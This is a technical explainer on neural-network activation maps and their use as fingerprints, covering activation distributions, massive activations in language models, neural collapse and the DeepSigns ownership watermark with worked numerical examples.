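# Activation maps as fingerprints of neural networks: watermarking, ownership verification and explanation

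## What activation maps and model fingerprints are

An activation map is the set of numbers that one layer of a neural network outputs for one input, such as a photograph or a sentence. The numbers depend on the network as well as the input, so two networks that process the same photograph produce different maps. Some researchers believe that, over many inputs, these numbers form a regular pattern that is unique to one network, like a person's fingerprint, and survives later changes to the network. They have used activations to hide an owner's mark inside a network, to recognise copies of a network, and to explain individual predictions.

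Developers want to be able to prove ownership of a large neural network because it is expensive to build, requiring proprietary data, a great deal of computing and skilled staff, yet anyone with access to the file can copy it. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The head of the French company Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a business partner, as Xu, Yue and colleagues recount in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025). Also in 2024, the Llama3-V team released a model derived from another group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without credit, and withdrew it after public criticism. Both cases ended with an admission, but when the other party denies copying, the owner needs evidence from the model itself.

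### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which takes in numbers, computes new ones and passes them on. The basic unit of a layer is the neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one further number, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's final outputs come close to the right answers. The weights and biases then stay fixed unless someone trains or edits the network again.

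Most layers then apply a simple fixed function, called the nonlinearity, to z. Without it, any stack of such layers would be equivalent to a single layer. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps every value to between 0 and 1. For example, a neuron with weights 0.5, 1 and −2 and a bias of 0.2 computes z = −0.8 from the inputs 2, −1 and 0.5. ReLU turns this into 0, and the sigmoid turns it into about 0.31. If the middle input is 1 instead of −1, z is 1.2, which ReLU leaves unchanged and the sigmoid turns into about 0.77.

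Researchers use "activation" both for z, the value before the nonlinearity, and for the value after it. If z follows a smooth bell curve centered on zero, half of the values after ReLU are exactly zero and none are negative. Researchers describing the distribution of a layer's activations therefore need to specify whether they measured them before or after the nonlinearity.

### What an activation map looks like

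In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes input from every number in the previous layer, and the activation map is a list with one entry per neuron. VGGNet, an image classifier from 2014, has a fully connected layer with about 103 million weights that outputs 4,096 numbers per image, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, the course notes for Stanford's CS231n.

A convolutional layer uses far fewer weights. Its filters are small grids of weights that slide across the image, and at each position the layer uses the same weights to compute a weighted sum of the patch underneath. Each filter produces a two-dimensional sheet of responses, and the layer stacks these sheets. VGGNet's first layer has 64 filters and takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so it outputs 224 × 224 × 64 numbers, about 3.2 million, from only 1,728 weights and a few biases. In CS231n, "activation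 map" means the sheet from a single filter. In watermarking research it usually means everything a layer outputs for one input, which is the meaning relevant to ownership.

Language models mostly consist of transformer blocks. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model keeps a table, called the hidden state, with one row per token and one column per feature. Each block computes an update from the table and adds it to the table. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that for a short sentence, the hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, holds roughly 40,000 numbers. The paper uses "activation" for a single number in the table, so the whole table corresponds to the activation map. The table grows with the length of the text, while the number of weights stays the same.

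### Static weights, changing activations

Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program and its activations to the program's memory while it runs. The compiled program is identical from one run to the next, while the contents of memory depend on both the program and the user's input.

Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, distinguish two kinds of ownership mark. The owner reads a static mark directly from the weights, and a dynamic mark from the network's response to particular inputs. These inputs form the trigger set, which the owner usually keeps secret. Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, in *DeepSigns*, an early system for writing marks into activations, argue that activations give more flexibility than weights because activations are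 "both data- and model-dependent".

That dependence on data also means that a model has a different distribution of activations for each collection of inputs. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) maps the activations of an image classifier using a million training images, and cautions that such a map contains only activations that occur within the sampled data. A fair comparison of two networks therefore requires giving both the same inputs, and a result on one dataset may not carry over to another.

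However, Sun and colleagues found a handful of very large activations in language models that stay nearly constant whatever the text. Part of a layer's output therefore behaves almost like a fixed part of the model.

### Heatmaps with a similar name

A "class activation map" is something else. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, wanted to find the parts of an image that lead a classifier to a given answer. They took the sheets from the last convolutional layer, multiplied each sheet by the weight connecting it to the class in question, and added up the results. At position (x, y) the map for one class is

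M(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + …

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the raw sheets. In their version of VGGNet, 1,024 sheets of 14 by 14 values shrink to one, which they then enlarge to the size of the image. The same activations yield a different picture for each class. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat lower part.

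"Heatmap" is a less confusing word for these pictures. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), also produces heatmaps, using weights computed from gradients. Many different sets of activation maps can add up to the same heatmap, so two networks with matching heatmaps can still have very different activations.

### Access to a model, and changes to it

An investigator with white-box access has the model's weights and can run the model and read its activations. With black-box access, the investigator can only send inputs and see the outputs, like a customer of an online service. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term grey-box for cases in between, where a provider exposes some internal information.

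Reading a mark from hidden activations requires white-box access, as Li and colleagues point out. Anyone could download Miqu's weights, so this was not a problem in that case. It is a serious obstacle when a competitor offers the copy only as a service, because the owner must first obtain the weights or persuade someone to hand over the activations. Black-box methods avoid this problem but are less accurate. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) attributes the gap to a model's outputs being more random and less stable than its parameters.

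People also alter models after copying them, often for ordinary reasons. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually for a new task, and it takes far less computation than training from scratch. Pruning sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero so that the model runs on weaker hardware. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits, and merging combines the weights of several models. Any of these changes produces a derived model. An unrelated model is one trained separately, even if it has the same architecture (the arrangement and sizes of its layers).

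### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a mark that the owner deliberately puts into a model and can later read with a secret key. A fingerprint is a feature the model already has, which an investigator compares with the same feature in a suspect model. Liu and colleagues make this distinction, but usage is not settled. They point out that one team's "instructional fingerprinting" and another's "backdoor watermarking" are the same kind of technique, in which the owner trains a model to give a set response to a secret prompt. Xu and colleagues use "fingerprinting" for both watermarks and fingerprints as defined here.

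An owner has to add a watermark before releasing the model, whereas fingerprinting works on models that are already in circulation. Watermarks also provide a different kind of evidence. If the watermark is a random string of 64 bits, an investigator reads 64 bits from the suspect model and computes the bit error rate, the share that disagree with the owner's string. A rate of zero is a perfect match, and an unrelated model should have a rate near 0.5. If each bit from an unrelated model behaves like a fair coin toss, a perfect match would occur by chance about once in 18 quintillion attempts.

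The investigator gets a similarity score from a fingerprint, since there is no random string to check, and must decide how high a score is high enough. That threshold depends on how similar unrelated models tend to be. Liu and colleagues therefore describe conclusions from fingerprints as generally probabilistic.

### The tests an ownership method must pass

Rouhani and colleagues set out several requirements for a watermark. The marked network has to keep its accuracy, and the owner, holding the key, has to be able to read the mark. The mark has to survive fine-tuning, pruning and attempts to overwrite it with another mark. It must not appear in other people's networks, because the owner would then accuse innocent developers. It should carry enough bits to be informative and leave no visible trace that would help a thief find and remove it. Marking and reading should also need little extra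 computing. A fingerprint automatically meets the accuracy requirement because nobody alters the model, and the requirement on the number of bits does not apply to it.

Some of these aims conflict. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an early static watermark by Uchida and colleagues, who marked an image classifier whose error rate without a mark was 8.04%. In a layer with 576 weights available for the mark, they could write 1,024 bits and read them all back correctly, while the classifier's error rate rose no higher than 8.47%. At 2,048 bits, about 28% of the bits came back wrong. Shorter marks survived 20 more rounds of training without a single error, but someone who knew the method could badly damage a mark by writing a second one of 256 bits over it.

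The names of the tests vary between papers. In *DeepSigns*, "reliability" means that the owner rarely misses a real copy, but in the survey by Xu and colleagues it means that unrelated models do not match.

| Test | Rouhani and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy kept | fidelity | fidelity | harmlessness |
| Mark readable | reliability | integrity | effectiveness |
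| Mark survives changes | robustness | robustness | robustness |
| No false accusations | integrity | integrity, for marks that are only present or absent | reliability |
| Enough bits | capacity | capacity | not listed |
| No visible trace | security | security, in the sense of resisting attack | stealthiness |

The test against false accusations is the hardest to settle by experiment. For marks that are either present or absent, Li and colleagues consider it fairly easy to design a method that always detects its own mark, but impossible to guarantee that it never detects the mark in a network that lacks it. A designer can only estimate how often such false detections occur and keep the rate low. An estimate from a few unrelated networks is weak evidence about the thousands an owner might one day examine.

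### Three claims in one

The idea that activations are a "characteristic fingerprint" combines three separate claims, and each of the following sections tests at least one.

Regularity is the claim that a layer's activations follow a recognisable distribution, such as a set of bell curves. Stability is the claim that this distribution, or a mark written into it, survives fine-tuning, pruning and other changes to the model. Specificity is the claim that the distribution or mark is unique to one model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires any fingerprint to have stability and specificity, which it calls robustness and uniqueness. It adds that an unrelated model should score low even when it shares the source model's architecture.

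Regularity, stability and specificity are separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A person's blood group is stable for life, but millions of people share it. Regularity can even count against specificity. If the activations of every network formed the same bell curves, the curves would be perfectly regular but useless for telling networks apart.

The uses of activations depend on the claims to different degrees. A watermark gets its specificity from the owner's random bits and secret key, so it mainly needs activations regular enough to embed the bits in and stable enough to preserve them. A fingerprint has no key, so its specificity must come from the network itself. Explanation needs a weaker form of specificity, because a heatmap that stays the same when someone replaces the model can't be explaining that model. On regularity, Rouhani and colleagues make the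 fairly modest assumption that a Gaussian mixture, a distribution made of several bell-shaped clusters, is a "reasonable approximation" of the activations in hidden layers.

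## Whether activations follow stable distributions

Activations depend on the data as well as the model, so a claim about their distribution is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) studies CLIP, a model that turns images and text into lists of numbers, and tests whether those lists have structure along particular axes that a random rotation would destroy. The lists for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, had strong structure. Those for images of random noise, sent through the same model, had none that the tests could detect (p-values of 0.62 and 0.81). The inputs an owner uses are therefore effectively part of the fingerprint.

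Whether the claim holds can also depend on which activations it covers. The activations of one neuron over many inputs can be distributed very differently from those of a whole layer for one input, which explains some of the apparent disagreement over whether activations are Gaussian (bell-shaped).

### Why sums of many terms form bell curves

A neuron's value z before the nonlinearity is a sum of many products, each a weight times an input. The central limit theorem states that a sum of many independent random terms approaches a Gaussian distribution as long as no term dominates, almost regardless of how the individual terms are distributed. For example, a single die is equally likely to show any number from 1 to 6, but the total of fifty dice closely follows a bell curve. In a layer with thousands of inputs, z is likewise close to Gaussian if the products are independent and similar in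 size.

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, turned this into an exact result for deep networks. They draw every weight independently at random, with a variance that shrinks as the layer gets wider so that the sum stays finite. Then they let the width of each layer go to infinity, one layer after another. In that limit every z is Gaussian with mean zero, and the covariance of its values for two inputs x and x′ follows from the layer below:

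K(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² · E[φ(z(x)) φ(z(x′))]

Here φ is the nonlinearity, σ_w² and σ_b² set the spread of the weights and biases, and E is the average over the Gaussian values in the layer below. With ReLU, σ_w² = 2 and no biases, the variance stays the same from layer to layer. ReLU sets the negative half of a symmetric bell curve to zero, which halves the average square, and the factor of 2 restores it.

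Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved a version in which all the layers widen together, which is closer to how people build networks. They assume independent, normally distributed weights and a nonlinearity that grows no faster than linearly, such as ReLU or the sigmoid.

Both theorems concern untrained networks. Training fits all the weights to the same data, so they are no longer independent of one another or of the inputs. The theorems also describe how z varies across random draws of the weights for a fixed input. This implies that in one very wide untrained network, a layer's pooled z values form a bell curve on a single photograph, but not that one neuron's values form a bell curve over a dataset. If half the photographs show cats and half show trucks, the neuron's values may well form two humps.

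Even before training, the result is only approximate for networks of realistic width. Wolinski and Arbel (2022), in *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks*, call the Gaussian hypothesis convenient but note that both theory and experiments challenge it at finite width. To keep z Gaussian in narrow networks, they had to design special combinations of nonlinearity and initial weights. Eftekhari and Papyan (2025), in *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations*, built a layer that pushes activations toward normality during training, which would be largely unnecessary if ordinary training already produced normal activations.

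Even if the theorems held for trained networks, they would make fingerprinting difficult. K depends only on the inputs, the depth, the nonlinearity and the two variances, so any two wide networks built and initialized the same way would have the same distribution.

### Clusters in trained classifiers

An image classifier has to separate its classes, and its last hidden layer usually contains a visible cluster for each one. That suggests a Gaussian mixture with one bell-shaped component per class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used this idea to flag inputs unlike the training data. They computed the average activation μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes the spread around the averages and which all classes share. The score for a new input with activations f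 is

M = max over c of −(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance from the input's activations to the nearest class. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. A very low score marks the input as unusual.

Lee, Lee and colleagues argue for the Gaussian assumption by noting that if the classes were Gaussian with a shared covariance, the best classifier would have the same mathematical form as the network's final layer. The reverse does not follow, since a final layer of that form can sit on top of clusters of many shapes. Their experiments test the assumption indirectly. Assigning each image to the nearest class average matched the accuracy of the original classifier on three datasets. In the detection test, they set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs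 in 100 classes, passed. Their method then detected 90.9% of images from LSUN, an unrelated collection, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method.

Much of that success may come from two steps added to the Gaussian fit, a small adjustment to each image before scoring and a combination of scores from several layers. On another pair of datasets, the Gaussian score from the last layer alone caught 54.5% of the unusual images, compared with 86.6% for the earlier method. With both additions, it caught 96.4%. The detector's success is therefore weak evidence that the clusters are Gaussian.

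*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the lengths of activation vectors vary far more than a Gaussian model with shared covariance allows. Rescaling every vector to the same length made the activations fit the model better and improved out-of-distribution detection.

*GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the values of each feature in the last hidden layer were consistent with a normal distribution, separately for each of 1,000 ImageNet classes. For one network with 1,280 features, 2.79% of the 1.28 million tests rejected normality. The rates for three other networks were 0.56%, 3.13% and 8.27%. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that the assumption of normality generally holds, and regard rejection rates near 3% as expected at 95% confidence.

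That reading seems too generous. The tests used Holm's correction, which sets a threshold so strict that if every distribution were normal, there would be only a 5% chance of even one rejection. The 2.79% rejected at that threshold amount to about 36,000 distributions that clearly depart from a bell curve. Such a strict threshold also lets moderately lopsided distributions pass easily. And because the tests take one feature at a time, they can't show that the features are jointly Gaussian.

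The answer also depends on how much deviation a researcher will accept. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) reports that tests rejected normality for every class in the output scores of a handwritten-digit classifier. With thousands of values per class, though, such tests detect departures too small to matter. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) instead applies a 10% tolerance to neuron activations on inputs that share a concept, and nearly everything passes. That standard is loose, because a flat distribution with the same mean and spread differs from the bell curve by less than 6 percentage points and would also pass. The paper's better evidence is that kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, moves toward 3, the Gaussian value, in deeper layers.

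Measurements thus show that activations cluster by class in classifiers, and a rough bell shape for single features within a class is reasonably well supported. The shared covariance is mostly a convenience that keeps the formulas simple and makes estimation possible with limited data. A Gaussian mixture is also a flexible description, because with enough components it can approximate almost any smooth distribution. Rouhani and colleagues assume one component per class and add a training penalty that tightens the clusters, so their networks fit the assumption partly by design. A method that uses only the average of each cluster needs weaker assumptions, because averages over many inputs stabilize whatever the cluster's shape, provided that a few rare, enormous values don't dominate them.

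### Neural collapse

The strongest evidence of regularity comes from the end of training. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers across three architectures and seven datasets, and kept the best one for each combination. They continued training long after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly, and at intervals recorded the averages and covariances of the last hidden layer's activations on the training images.

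They found the same four trends across the board, and named the combination neural collapse:

- The activations of images in the same class converge on the class average, so the spread within a class shrinks toward zero.
- The class averages, measured from their common center, move to equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of each angle approaches −1/(C − 1). For ten classes this is about 96 degrees.
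- The weights of the final layer line up with the class averages.
- The network's decision comes down to picking the class with the nearest average.

Neural collapse describes the averages and spreads of activation clusters, but not whether the shrinking clusters are bell-shaped. It is also a poor basis for identifying a network. If every well-trained ten-class classifier ends up with the same ten equally spaced clusters, only the orientation and scale of the arrangement can distinguish one classifier from another.

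The collapse is also much weaker on new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the activations of ResNet18, a standard network, collapsed on the training images of the CIFAR-10 dataset but not on its test images. In several settings, stronger collapse on the training data accompanied worse performance elsewhere. An owner who tests a suspect model on the original training images may therefore see more tightly clustered activations than someone who uses new images.

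### Zeros, heavy tails and massive activations

The nonlinearity causes the simplest departure from a normal distribution. If z follows a standard normal distribution, the values after ReLU have a mean of about 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.58. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would put about a quarter of its values below zero, but ReLU outputs are never negative. It would also lack their spike at exactly zero.

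Language models depart from the Gaussian in another way, through a few extreme outliers. Each block adds to the hidden state, so one might expect from the central limit theorem that the values would be roughly Gaussian, and most are. *Expected Attention* (2025), which presents a method for compressing a language model's working memory, reports that hidden states have a single peak and are roughly Gaussian apart from these outliers. It cites earlier work that found more pointed, longer-tailed distributions inside the attention and feed-forward layers, the two parts of a transformer block. It also stresses that it uses the Gaussian shape without trying to explain it, so the shape is a modelling convenience in its method.

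Kurtosis indicates how much outliers matter. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (2026) reports the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, so zero for a Gaussian) of individual features in three trained architectures, and the median is only 0.55, a mild departure from Gaussian. Kurtosis is much higher when all the hidden-state values are pooled. *Softpick* (2025) reports 33,510 for a language model with 340 million weights, which fell to 340 when softmax, the standard function for distributing attention, was replaced with another function. The typical feature is therefore close to normal, but a handful of entries produce very heavy tails, whose size depends on the choice of attention function.

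These entries are the massive activations that Sun and colleagues described. They call a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, the median size was 0.2 and about 99% of values were below 1.1, but the four largest were roughly 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. In a table of 40,000 numbers, those four alone raise the standard deviation to about 16. A bell curve with that standard deviation would put only about 1% of the values between −0.2 and 0.2, but half of them lie there.

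Massive activations are consistent in location and size. In LLaMA2-7B they appear in features 1415 and 2533, on the first token of the text and on the first period or line break. They emerge in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Over 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero, the model's average accuracy on a set of question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%, but fixing them at their averages left accuracy unchanged. They act like the constant bias b in a neuron's formula. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the whole hidden-state vector of a token with massive activations keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers.

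Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to their source in six models from four families. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, feature 894 controls them. When the first token enters the second block's feed-forward layer, this feature has a value of about 8.8, while all others stay below 2 in absolute value. When Mao and colleagues fed the layer random numbers, massive activations appeared if they put the largest number in position 894, but not if they put it in another position, such as 0 or 1742.

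This happens because the layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so its output grows with the square of a large input value, faster than the linear growth that Matthews and colleagues assume. Feature 894 also affects the output almost entirely through one column of weights, which accounts for 99.98% of its combined squared effect. Because one term dominates the sum, the central limit theorem no longer applies.

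Vision models show a similar jump. In *ActiveMark*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2025) found that activation sizes rise sharply from block 18 of the image model DINOv2 and block 12 of CLIP, and they used this jump to decide where to place a watermark.

### Measurements across 27 language models

In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Tian and colleagues ran 27 model versions from eight families on the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens of code, mathematics, web pages and other material. They recorded the mean, spread and extremes of the activations in every layer, and focused on the largest absolute value.

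Among models with roughly 30 billion weights, the peaks ranged from 132 in a Qwen3.5 model to 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it, more than 5,000 times as high. Of the 24 models in the main comparison, 20 had massive activations as Sun and colleagues define them. The peaks jumped in an early or middle layer and then stayed high in Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, as in LLaMA2, but grew gradually with depth in Qwen3.5 and Gemma.

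The measurements vary little from one set of texts to another. Chen and colleagues repeated them on random subsets of 1,000 texts for four models, and the peak varied by 10% at most. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) gives a peak of around 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, close to the 7,968 that Chen and colleagues measured. It also lists peaks of only 30 to 40 for Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B. Peaks from different studies may not be comparable, because in some models the largest values occur only on the first token, and a study that leaves out that token will miss them. Number formats can also distort results. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), Gemma-3's activations exceed 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit format, and turn into infinities.

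Peak size clearly varies between families, but it is only one number, and it reveals little about the thousands of ordinary features.

### After fine-tuning, quantization and pruning

Chen and colleagues also compared related versions of the same models, which gives some evidence about how stable activations are. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. The last row of the table compares two stages of one model's original training.

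| Change | Model | Peak before | Peak after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 7,968 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 13,312 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-32B | 30,848 | 22,144 |
| Adaptation to images | Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 8,256 |
| Adaptation to images | Qwen2.5-32B | 30,848 | 22,144 |
| Training from 5 to 20 trillion tokens | Ling-mini | 7,648 | 10,240 |

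Instruction tuning left the high plateau in the middle layers almost unchanged and mainly altered the late layers. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that massive activations occur on the same kinds of token in LLaMA2-7B and its chat version. Changes of up to 1.6 times are small compared with the differences between model families. Still, the table covers a few models and a single statistic, and the versions may differ in ways their developers have not disclosed.

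Quantization affects activations most directly when it rounds them as well as the weights. Suppose an 8-bit format with 127 steps on either side of zero has to cover values up to 13,248, the peak activation in Qwen2.5-7B. Each step is then about 104 wide, so an ordinary value of 5 rounds to zero. Chen and colleagues found in a small test that larger peaks came with larger rounding errors.

Some workarounds for this cause a bigger problem for fingerprints. Methods such as QuaRot and SpinQuant rotate the activations, mixing the features so that no single one carries the outliers. The model's answers stay nearly the same, but the distribution of each feature changes. An investigator who compared the original with the rotated copy feature by feature could conclude that they were unrelated.

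The best available argument that activations stay stable under pruning is a calculation. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve around zero, the half closest to zero contributes about 7% of the sum of squared weights. Removing that half would reduce the spread of z by about 4%, provided the inputs are independent, average zero and have similar spreads. Real layers break those conditions, and small errors can build up over dozens of layers. Rouhani and colleagues report that their watermark survives pruning, which suggests that certain class averages survive it too, but they did not measure how pruning affects the rest of the distribution.

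## DeepSigns: a watermark written into average activations

DeepSigns, which Rouhani and colleagues published in 2019, can embed two watermarks in a classifier. The one in a hidden layer is a string of bits written into the average activations of classes, and reading it requires white-box access. The one in the output layer is either present or absent, and the owner can check for it through an online service. Unlike the earlier watermark that Uchida and colleagues embedded in a network's weights, the hidden-layer bits appear only when the network processes the right inputs.

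Both marks are possible because many networks with different weights reach nearly the same accuracy. An owner can therefore steer training toward one that classifies well and also carries the mark.

### The owner's secrets

Rouhani and colleagues assume that activations follow a Gaussian mixture with one component per class, but they say another distribution could be used instead. In a 2018 preprint, they also concede that activations "may not strictly follow" a mixture by default. Because each component stands for a class, in practice the mark goes into the average activations of the images in a class.

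The owner first prepares a secret key with three parts:

- One or more classes, picked at random, that will carry the mark.
- A trigger set of training images from those classes. Rouhani and colleagues used 1% of the training data, which is 600 images for MNIST, a collection with 60,000 handwritten digits for training.
- A projection matrix A, filled with random numbers from a standard normal distribution. It has a row for each of the M features in the layer and a column for each of the N bits that a class will carry.

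The owner also draws N random bits for each secret class. Each column of the matrix has an entry for every feature in the layer, so each bit depends on all the features, and a thief cannot delete a bit by removing a single neuron.

### From averages to bits

To read the bits of a class, the owner averages the layer's activations over the trigger images of that class. The result is a list μ of M numbers. The owner multiplies it by the matrix and applies the sigmoid function σ:

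G = σ(μ · A)

A value of G above 0.5 counts as a 1, and any other value as a 0. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, so a bit is 1 exactly when its projection (the number before the sigmoid) is positive.

Suppose that a layer has three features, with averages (1.0, −0.5, 2.0), and that the class carries two bits. The rows of the matrix are (0.5, −1.0), (1.0, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.3). The first column gives the first projection and the second column gives the second:

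1.0 × 0.5 + (−0.5) × 1.0 + 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.6

1.0 × (−1.0) + (−0.5) × 0.4 + 2.0 × 0.3 = −0.6

The sigmoid turns these into about 0.83 and 0.35, which round to the bits 1 0. Before marking, these bits are accidental, and another random matrix would probably produce different ones. If the owner's string is 1 1, the second bit is wrong, and the network needs more training until the averages produce 1 1.

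### Training the mark into the network

Training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Rouhani and colleagues add two terms to it:

loss = loss₀ + λ₁ · loss₁ + λ₂ · loss₂

Here loss₀ is the ordinary classification loss, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the additions. Both were 0.01 in the experiments.

The first addition tidies up the clusters:

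loss₁ = Σ ‖μᵢ − f(x)‖² − Σ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²

The first sum covers images x of the secret classes, where f(x) is the activation map of x. This sum shrinks when the activations of a secret class i gather closely around their average μᵢ. The second sum covers every pair of a secret class i and an ordinary class j. It is subtracted, so the loss falls as the two classes' averages move apart. The 2018 preprint uses a slightly different formula with the same purpose. According to the preprint, a large λ₁ can harm accuracy.

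The second addition writes the bits:

loss₂ = −Σ [b ln G + (1 − b) ln(1 − G)]

The sum has one term for each bit b of the owner's string, calculated from the corresponding value of G. If b is 1, the term is −ln G, which is close to zero when G is close to 1 and grows without limit as G approaches 0. If b is 0, the term is close to zero when G is close to 0 and grows without limit as G approaches 1. The sum changes smoothly with G, so ordinary training methods can calculate how to change the averages, and then the weights, to reduce it.

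In the example, loss₂ starts at about 1.22, and most of that comes from the wrong second bit. The second column of the matrix is −1.0 for the first feature, so lowering that feature's average raises the second projection. Suppose that training changes the averages to (0.4, 0.1, 2.1). The projections become

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 + 2.1 × 0.8 = 1.98

0.4 × (−1.0) + 0.1 × 0.4 + 2.1 × 0.3 = 0.27

Both projections are positive, so the bits are 1 1, and loss₂ has fallen to about 0.70. But the second bit is correct only by a small margin. If later training raised the first average from 0.4 to 0.7, the second projection would drop to −0.03 and its bit would flip back to 0. The first projection would be 2.13, so its bit would stay 1. A mark therefore survives if the averages drift too little to change the sign of any projection, whether or not the activations form bell curves.

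To check a suspect network, the owner runs the trigger images through it, averages the activations, reads the bits and computes the bit error rate. Rouhani and colleagues conclude that the network is a copy if the rate is zero in any marked layer. They describe the owner sending the trigger images to a remote service and getting activations back, but an online service would rarely provide them.

### A mark that only needs the outputs

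For a suspect network that returns nothing but labels, Rouhani and colleagues train the owner's network to give arbitrary answers to secret images. To avoid disturbing its normal answers, they use images whose activations land in regions that training images rarely reach. The owner proceeds in four steps:

1. Run the training data through the finished network, record the activations, and compress them to fewer dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
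2. Generate random images. Keep an image only if few training activations lie within a fixed distance of its own, and give it a random label. Collect 20 times as many images as the final key needs.
3. Train the network further on these images mixed with ordinary training data, until it gives the assigned labels more than 99% of the time. Use a tenth of the original learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights.
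4. Keep only the images that the marked network labels as assigned and the original network did not. Draw the final key images at random from these.

The owner later sends the key images to the suspect service and counts mismatches, meaning answers that differ from the assigned labels. An exact copy has none. An unrelated network has no reason to prefer the assigned label, so with C classes it gives that label with probability 1/C. The chance of exactly k mismatches among K key images is then

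P(k) = (K choose k) · (1 − 1/C)ᵏ · (1/C)ᴷ⁻ᵏ

With 10 classes and 20 key images, an unrelated network should have 18 mismatches on average. Rouhani and colleagues set the threshold at 13 mismatches, the highest value that keeps the chance of a false alarm below 0.1%. A network falls below the threshold if it gets at least eight answers right, which happens by chance about 0.04% of the time. With 1,000 classes the threshold is 19, so two correct answers out of 20 are enough. The chance of getting at least two right by luck is about 0.02%.

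This calculation assumes that the suspect network's answers are independent of the assigned labels. In the 2018 preprint, Rouhani and colleagues support this assumption by arguing that networks trained on the same task often draw similar boundaries between classes, but that the sparsely occupied regions are specific to each network. If so, the activations themselves are specific to a network, whereas the specificity of the hidden-layer mark comes from the owner's random bits.

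### Accuracy after marking

Rouhani and colleagues marked four image classifiers. The hidden-layer marks went into the second-to-last layer.

| Network | Images | Accuracy without a mark | With 20 output keys | With hidden-layer bits | Bits per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 98.54% | 98.59% | 98.13% | 4 |
| Small convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 78.47% | 81.46% | 80.70% | 4 |
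| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 91.42% | 91.48% | 92.02% | 128 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 74.72% | 74.21% | not reported | none |

The largest drop in accuracy was about half a percentage point, and some marked networks did better than the originals. Rouhani and colleagues attribute the gains to the extra loss terms, which may keep a network from memorizing its training data. The gain of two to three points for the small convolutional network is more likely due to a weak starting point. Bellafqira and Coatrieux (2022), who propose a rival watermark in *DICTION*, report 86.81% for the same design without a mark, so the marked network's 80.70% is weak evidence of how the mark affects accuracy.

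The table also has a gap for ImageNet, the hardest of the three datasets. In *SoK*, an independent comparison of eleven watermarking methods, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) put the hidden-layer mark into an ImageNet classifier. Its accuracy fell by more than three points, compared with about one point for the other methods. The claim that marking activations barely reduces accuracy therefore holds for small image sets, but not for the largest one tested in these studies.

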